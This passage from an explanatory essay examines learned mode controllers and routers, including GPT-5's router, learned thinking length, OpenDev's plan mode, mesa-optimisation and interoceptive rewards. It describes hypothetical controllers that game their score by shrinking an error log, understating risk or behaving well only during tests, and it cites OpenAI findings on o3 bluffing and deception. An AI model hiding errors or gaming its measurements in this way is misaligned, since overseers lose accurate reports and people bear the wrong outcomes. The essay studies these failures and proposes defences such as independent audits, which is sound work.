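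The verdicts on the other 14 modules come only from language models reading the code. The models cited line numbers as evidence, but Chen and colleagues did not check how often different auditors would reach the same verdicts. They also do not name the agent. The counts describe one system and do not estimate how common the problem is. In the second system, the audited module performed a real calculation, but a missing list entry disconnected the check that should have distinguished meaningful results from noise.

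The main danger of an unused controller is that people will trust it. A firm that believed its agent had a working "check" mode might stop checking payments itself. Any goals the controller had would pose little danger, because they could not affect the system.

Gubernaut's faulty practice run, in which arousal could never rise, was a mild case of the same problem, because the results were good and the fault could not be seen from them. An engineer could test for this by deliberately holding arousal at zero and comparing the replies with those from the working controller. If the replies were equally calm, the arithmetic that chooses the posture would be adding nothing the judges could detect.

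## Learned mode selectors and the goals they can acquire

Gubernaut's rule stays the same however people respond to it, but the controller that OpenAI gave ChatGPT in August 2025 learned from its users. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model that works through harder ones at length before replying, and a router that chose between them. The router was therefore close to a mode controller, although two separate models can also differ in what they know.

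### How the GPT-5 router learned

The router selected a model based on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, whether the answer needed tools, and what the user had asked for. For example, a user could write "think hard about this" to get the reasoning model. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals that included when users switched models themselves, which responses they preferred, and how often the answers were correct.

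These signals can conflict. Suppose that on hard questions the fast model is right 60% of the time and the reasoning model 90%. Users dislike waiting, so they approve of 70% of the fast replies but only 50% of the slow ones. If approval has a weight of *w* in the training score and correctness has a weight of 1 − *w*, the two models score:

- fast model: 0.7*w* + 0.6(1 − *w*) = 0.6 + 0.1*w*
- reasoning model: 0.5*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*) = 0.9 − 0.4*w*

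The reasoning model scores higher only if *w* is below 0.6. Above that, training would teach the router to send hard questions to the model that gets more of them wrong. OpenAI's announcement does not include the weights it used.

There is some evidence that users favour speed. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company shortened two of the thinking-time settings for its GPT-5.2 Thinking model in January 2026 because users preferred faster responses. People made that decision, but a router trained on the same preferences could also learn to choose shorter thinking times.

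A user's decision to switch models is also an incomplete signal. Switching to the reasoning model after a poor answer is evidence that the router chose badly, but that evidence is missing when the user believes the poor answer.

### From a router to a slider

GPT-5's router was unpopular at first. Fortune (2025) reported that developers complained of worse performance, that many critics blamed the router, and that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model.

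OpenAI also used the router for safety, sending sensitive parts of conversations, such as those in which a user showed acute distress, to reasoning models. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that its fast model now handled these parts equally well and would receive them instead. OpenAI made this decision itself, so at least part of the routing seems to have followed a rule that people had set.

OpenAI then withdrew automatic switching, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. In December 2025, it removed the feature from the free plan and from Go, a cheap subscription, "to maximize choice". Users on those plans would get the fast model unless they selected Thinking. On 14 September 2026, OpenAI also removed automatic switching from the more expensive Plus and Pro plans, except when ChatGPT switches for safety.

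By then, the two modes no longer needed separate models. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in August that a single model would give Plus and Pro users both quick answers and longer reasoning, and that they could set the amount of thought with a slider. Free users got a "Think" button. In October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* warned Plus and Pro users that asking ChatGPT to "think harder" would not change the thinking level. A later version of that page still describes an optional ChatGPT Business setting that automatically gives some questions extra thought, so OpenAI has not completely abandoned automatic selection.

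This history is not evidence that the router had acquired a bad goal. OpenAI said in December that its reason was choice, and people can dislike a router because it makes mistakes. Users, rather than the router, must now recognise which of their questions are hard. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* points out that this is difficult because people have learned to expect faster technology to be better, whereas in AI slower is often better.

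### Learning how long to think

A model can also learn to adjust its own reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) describes a version of the Thinking model that was faster on simple tasks and more persistent on complex ones. The technology news site TestingCatalog reported that the fast version of GPT‑5.1 also determined when to think for longer. In these models, the network that answers the question also sets how much reasoning to do first, whereas MetaCtrl supervises a model from outside.

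One way to teach this is to reward correct answers and charge the model for length. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point and every thousand tokens (pieces of words) costs *c*. The model can write a short chain of reasoning of 1,000 tokens or a long one of 8,000, with these chances of being right:

| Question | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 97% |
| Hard | 30% | 80% |

Long reasoning uses 7,000 more tokens than short reasoning, which lowers its score by 7*c*. It therefore scores higher than short reasoning on easy questions only if 7*c* is less than 0.02, and on hard questions only if 7*c* is less than 0.5. Any value of *c* between about 0.003 and 0.071 rewards the model for telling easy questions from hard ones. If *c* is 0.02, for instance, short reasoning scores higher on easy questions (0.93, compared with 0.81), and long reasoning scores higher on hard questions (0.64,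 compared with 0.28).

If *c* is 0.1, short reasoning scores higher on every question, so the model learns to give up early on hard ones. If *c* is zero, it learns to reason at length about everything. The model's apparent patience or laziness follows from the designer's choice of how much a correct answer is worth.

OpenAI reports that, in its own tests, GPT-5 with thinking outperformed the company's earlier reasoning model, o3, while producing 50–80% fewer output tokens. Because these are two different models, the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning when to stop.

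Putting the choice inside the model also makes it harder to examine. An engineer can record every decision a separate router makes, or replace the router with a fixed rule. When the same network decides how long to reason and what to answer, the engineer may have no separate part to replace, but can still set outside limits, such as a maximum number of tokens.

### Modes that restrict what an agent can do

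A coding agent's mode can determine what the agent can change as well as how much reasoning it does. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, a program in which language models write and run software. The agent can read and change files in Normal Mode but has only read-only tools in Plan Mode.

OpenDev enforces this with an approved list. In Plan Mode, ordinary code removes any tool not on the list before the model sees which tools it can use. If the model decides while planning that a file needs editing, it has no editing tool to call. In Normal Mode, other protections, such as requests for the user's approval and a list of dangerous commands, guard against mistakes.

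The user's settings also determine which language model does each kind of work. Bui notes that a learned router could make this choice instead. That would be a modest change, because a bad choice of model would mostly waste money or produce worse code. Letting a learned controller switch from Plan Mode to Normal Mode would be riskier, since that switch lets the agent change files. If only a command typed by the user can make the switch, the agent cannot learn to make it, but it could still learn to write plans that persuade the user to switch.

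### What mesa-optimisation adds

Training can teach a controller a bad rule. It could also produce a controller that pursues an outcome and works out for itself how to achieve it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues named this mesa-optimisation in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019).

"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes two searches. In the outer one, the training process adjusts a system's parameters to increase a score, called the base objective. Sometimes the trained system also searches when it runs, considering possible actions or plans and picking those that do best by an objective represented inside it. Such a system is a mesa-optimiser, and its internal objective is the mesa-objective.

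A learned system's own objective, its mesa-objective, can differ from the training objective because training rewards behaviour. Two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour in every training situation receive the same score, but they may lead to different behaviour later. Similarly, evolution selected human beings for passing on their genes, but people pursue things like food, comfort and affection, and many use contraception.

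Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimiser only if it searches for ways to achieve a result, so producing a useful result is not enough. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the people who designed it did the searching.

Like the bottle cap, a simple router can be a product of optimization without optimizing anything itself. For example, a router might give a question 2 points if it contains mathematics, 1 point if it is long and 3 points if the user asks for careful thought, then select the reasoning model if the total is at least 3. A long mathematical question would get 3 points and go to the reasoning model, while a short one would get 2 and go to the fast model. Training may have set the points to values that please users, but the finished router only adds them up. It does not represent user satisfaction or compare ways to achieve it.

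The router would become a mesa-optimiser if training gave it three further abilities:

1. It predicts what would follow from each choice, for example how the user would rate the reply.
2. It ranks these predictions by some internal standard.
3. It selects whatever ranks highest, including in situations where its training never showed it what to do.

Controller D already does this in a small way when it predicts how many payments will go out, as do the maximising controllers discussed in the section on the cost of deciding how to decide. Their designers specified what to maximise, whereas a mesa-optimiser's objective comes from training and may never have been written down.

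Most routers have little need for search. They must choose quickly between a few options and get feedback soon afterwards, so a learned table or a simple classifier may do nearly as well. The trained gates in models of the brain are similar. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to be more useful when a system faces many different situations and has too little room to store a separate response to each. A controller that manages an AI agent for several days, deciding when to plan, spend money or ask for help, fits that description much better than a router that picks one of two models.

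"Risks from Learned Optimization" also describes a case in which good behaviour in training is misleading. A mesa-optimiser that cares about the future, and understands that training will change it if it behaves badly, has a reason to behave well until training ends. A mode controller of this kind might choose check mode during every test and stop checking once the firm relied on it. It would need to know a lot about its own situation, which a simple router does not.

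### Controller B and the error log

An incentive to avoid checking can arise from an ordinary score. Suppose that the firm now trains controller B in a new way. B earns 1 point for every step in act mode and loses 5 for every error that appears in the log. A step in check mode earns nothing. If a proportion *p* of the steps in act mode lead to a logged error, acting is worth

1 − 5*p*,

so B does better by acting only when *p* is below 20%.

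At first, 30% of the payments are wrong and the log records every error. Acting is worth 1 − 5 × 0.3 = −0.5, so B learns to check, which is what the firm wants. But suppose B can also choose how detailed the log is, and a brief log misses two out of three errors.

| Log | Real errors | Logged errors | Value of acting to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 30% | 30% | −0.5 |
| Brief | 30% | 10% | 0.5 |

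With the brief log, B does better by acting. Over 1,000 steps it earns 500 points, while the firm makes 300 wrong payments. If the score had counted every error, B would have lost 500 points.

B doesn't have to understand any of this. If training tries small random variations of B's rule, it will favour the versions that happen to keep a brief log and then act, because they score higher. The result could be a simple habit or a controller that predicts its score and looks for ways to raise it.

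The firm can test whether B has a goal of its own or only a habit by locking the log to full detail without training B any further. If B has only a habit, it will probably keep acting and lose half a point per step on average. If B predicts its score correctly, and so has a goal of its own, it will either go back to checking or look for another way to keep errors out of the log, such as sending the riskiest payments at night when the log is off.

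Whether B gains by changing the log also depends on how many steps it counts in its score. Suppose that switching to a brief log lowers B's score by 20 points, once. Acting then earns half a point more per step than checking, so B takes 40 steps to recover the loss. A controller that counted only the next step would leave the log alone, while one that counted the next 1,000 would gain 500 − 20 = 480 points by changing it. Training B on single steps would therefore remove this particular incentive, but B would also ignore any later benefit of checking.

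Taking the measurement away from B would be safer. Accountants could inspect a random 10% of payments, with B unable to predict or influence the selection, and deduct 50 points for each wrong one. If this replaces the deduction for logged errors, the average deduction for acting is 0.1 × 0.3 × 50 = 1.5, so acting is worth −0.5 again and hiding errors from the log no longer improves B's score. B would learn more slowly, because only about 3 payments in 100 would lead to a deduction, and the accountants would have to be good at finding errors.

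### Fixed steering and learned goals

Giving the controller a fixed rule does not remove every goal from the system. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's account of the brain illustrates this. It divides the brain into two parts, one that learns from scratch and one that does not (Byrnes (2026), in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*).

The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume. Its first outputs are useless, but it improves through experience. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the brainstem and hypothalamus, and contains circuits that the genes specify in advance. Byrnes compares these circuits to the part of a company's tax software that attaches a particular form for a particular state.

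Some of these circuits act alone. A dark shape expanding in the upper part of a mouse's view is often a diving bird, and the mouse's brainstem seems to link a detector for such shapes directly to a circuit for running away. Byrnes argues that the detector can't be in the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its patterns during life and genes can't specify in advance which neurons will store this pattern.

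Hunger is closer to a change of mode. When an animal is short of food, the Steering Subsystem produces the feeling of hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for finding food, and reduces fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. In Byrnes's account, inherited rules make this change, so no inner agent has to decide that the animal should be hungry.

The rewards also help determine which goals the Learning Subsystem acquires. Byrnes suggests, as a simplification, that a human brainstem rewards high social status and a squirrel's rewards burying nuts in autumn, so similar learning algorithms produce very different behaviour. A person can also want to get out of debt, even though the Steering Subsystem has no concept of debt. Byrnes thinks such goals come from innate drives combined with what the person has learned.

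A learned goal can replace the drive that helped produce it. Byrnes expects an AI that starts with no knowledge to need a built-in drive for curiosity. Once it knows a lot and is trying to invent a better solar cell, its designers could probably switch that drive off. The AI would still seek surprising information, because it would have learned that this helps it invent things.

Byrnes supports this broad sketch of the brain by pointing out that the forebrain region that roughly corresponds to the Learning Subsystem takes up 87% of the brain in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. These figures fit the claim that flexible behaviour needs a large learning system, but they don't establish how rewards produce particular goals. The more limited point about controllers doesn't depend on the anatomy, because a fixed rule that gives rewards can train an agent with goals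 whether or not the brain works that way.

The learner can also act on what the fixed part measures. A fixed circuit that uses sweetness as a sign of energy will respond to an artificial sweetener that contains almost none, and the person learns that a diet drink tastes like sugar.

The same could happen with controller A. Suppose a trained language model prepares the payments and earns a reward for each one that goes out. The model might learn to copy each supplier's name from the order instead of the invoice, because this lowers the alarm from 0.7 to 0.55, which is below A's threshold. A still has no goal and has followed its rule every time, but the model it is supposed to regulate has learned to keep it in act mode.

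### When a regulating signal becomes a target

Some designers put the regulating signals into the reward deliberately. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, takes inspiration from interoception, the body's sense of its own internal condition. In this proposal, an AI agent keeps track of variables such as its energy, temperature or uncertainty, each with a preferred range. The agent's reward is

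*r* = *r*(task) − λ*c*,

where *r*(task) is the reward for the task, *c* is a weighted total of how far the variables have strayed from their ranges, and λ sets how much this matters.

The same variables can set the agent's mode directly, through a temperature that controls how random its choices are. Suppose one action has a value of 1 and another 0.5. Under the formula, the agent picks the better action about 73% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and more than 99% of the time at 0.1. When the agent is in trouble, a designer can lower the temperature to make the agent cautious, or raise it to make the agent explore.

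Candia-Rivera contrasts such variables with "passive telemetry", which has no influence on control. A fixed controller's telemetry falls between the two, because it influences the mode but is not part of any reward. Once a measurement enters the reward, the agent gains by improving the measurement, even if the condition it is meant to represent does not improve.

For example, let the variable be the agent's estimate, *u*, of the chance that a payment is wrong. The preferred maximum is 0.1, and the agent loses half a point for every 0.1 above that. A payment earns 1 point. If the true chance is 0.3 and the agent estimates it correctly, the penalty is 1 point and the payment is worth nothing. If the agent learns to estimate 0.1 for the same payment, the penalty disappears and the payment is worth 1 point. The same false estimate would also indicate to a controller that no check is needed.

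The proposal requires the agent's estimates to be accurate and well calibrated, so a false estimate would violate its criteria. But a reward based only on the formula does not enforce them. A designer could add a penalty of *W* times the squared difference between the estimate and the result, counting a wrong payment as 1 and a correct one as 0. The estimate with the highest average reward is then

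*u* = 0.3 − 2.5/*W*,

as long as *W* is at least 12.5. If *W* is 25, the agent does best to estimate 0.2, and if *W* is 250, it does best to estimate 0.29. A heavier penalty brings the estimate closer to the truth, but the agent always gains by understating the risk slightly. As with controller B, it would be better to measure the variable somewhere the agent cannot alter it.

The formula also lets a large enough task reward outweigh the penalty for severe internal instability. Candia-Rivera suggests that subtracting this penalty may ensure that success at the task "cannot compensate" for such instability. But if the penalty is 10 points and the task earns 11, the agent still gains by doing the task. Preventing this requires a fixed limit that no reward can override.

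### Evidence from trained models

Trained models sometimes learn to satisfy a score instead of doing the task. OpenAI acknowledges that a reasoning model may learn to lie about having completed a task, or to sound too sure of an uncertain answer, because this earns a high reward in training. To test for this, the company removed the images from questions about them. Its o3 model still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In a large set of conversations typical of real use, OpenAI found deception in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's.

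Answers that describe the missing images are good evidence of bluffing, because no honest answer could describe them, but they are weaker evidence of a goal. If nearly every image question in o3's training had an answer, o3 could have learned the habit of always giving one without representing the reward at all. A better test would change what earns the reward, explain the change to the model, and check whether it finds a new way to score well. The large difference between the two models suggests that designers can reduce bluffing by training differently.

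A selector trained to maximise user satisfaction could also learn to prefer whichever mode flatters users most, because OpenAI admits that reducing flattery can reduce satisfaction. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too agreeable. In later tests with prompts meant to provoke flattery, the rate of flattering replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% with GPT-5.

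These results support the claim that training can reward the appearance of success, but none of them concerns a separate mode controller. Nothing in OpenAI's description of its router suggests that the router searched for ways to raise its score. It is still unknown whether today's learned selectors contain goals of their own.

### The case for learning

Fixed rules have serious problems too. A designer might send every question of more than 500 words to a reasoning model. A long letter that needs only proofreading would then get too much thought, and a one-line question about whether a large number is prime would get too little. Adding exceptions would help, but as with controller A and Ashby's law, there may be too many to write by hand. Byrnes makes the same argument about brains, noting that evolution could not have built in a detector for the smell of one particular tree.

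Learned selectors can also adapt when circumstances change. Suppose the firm's suppliers adopt new software that makes honest invoices look unusual and raises their alarm to 0.65. Controller A now checks every payment. If only 2% of these payments are wrong, acting averages 1 − 5 × 0.02 = 0.9 points per payment under B's score. Over 1,000 payments, a controller that had learned this would score 900 points, while A would score nothing and leave the suppliers unpaid. A designer could raise A's threshold, but someone would first have to notice the problem.

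Like a trained gate, B would occasionally have to break its own rule to discover such a change. In the invoice program, the firm could limit these trials to small payments and have an accountant review each one afterwards. It could then freeze B's rule and repeat the training only when the results got worse.

Freezing prevents B from learning new ways to avoid errors in the log, and gives engineers time to test the rule before the program uses it. OpenAI's router kept learning while people used it. But freezing does not make a mesa-optimiser safe, because a controller that has already learned to search for ways to raise its score can keep searching with the same parameters.

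The harm a learned selector can do depends partly on what it can control. A router that can only choose between a fast model and a slow one, and cannot change its own records, has few ways to pursue a bad goal even if it has one. If a router can also edit its records, grant itself new tools or decide when people see its mistakes, a small error in its training score could do far more damage.
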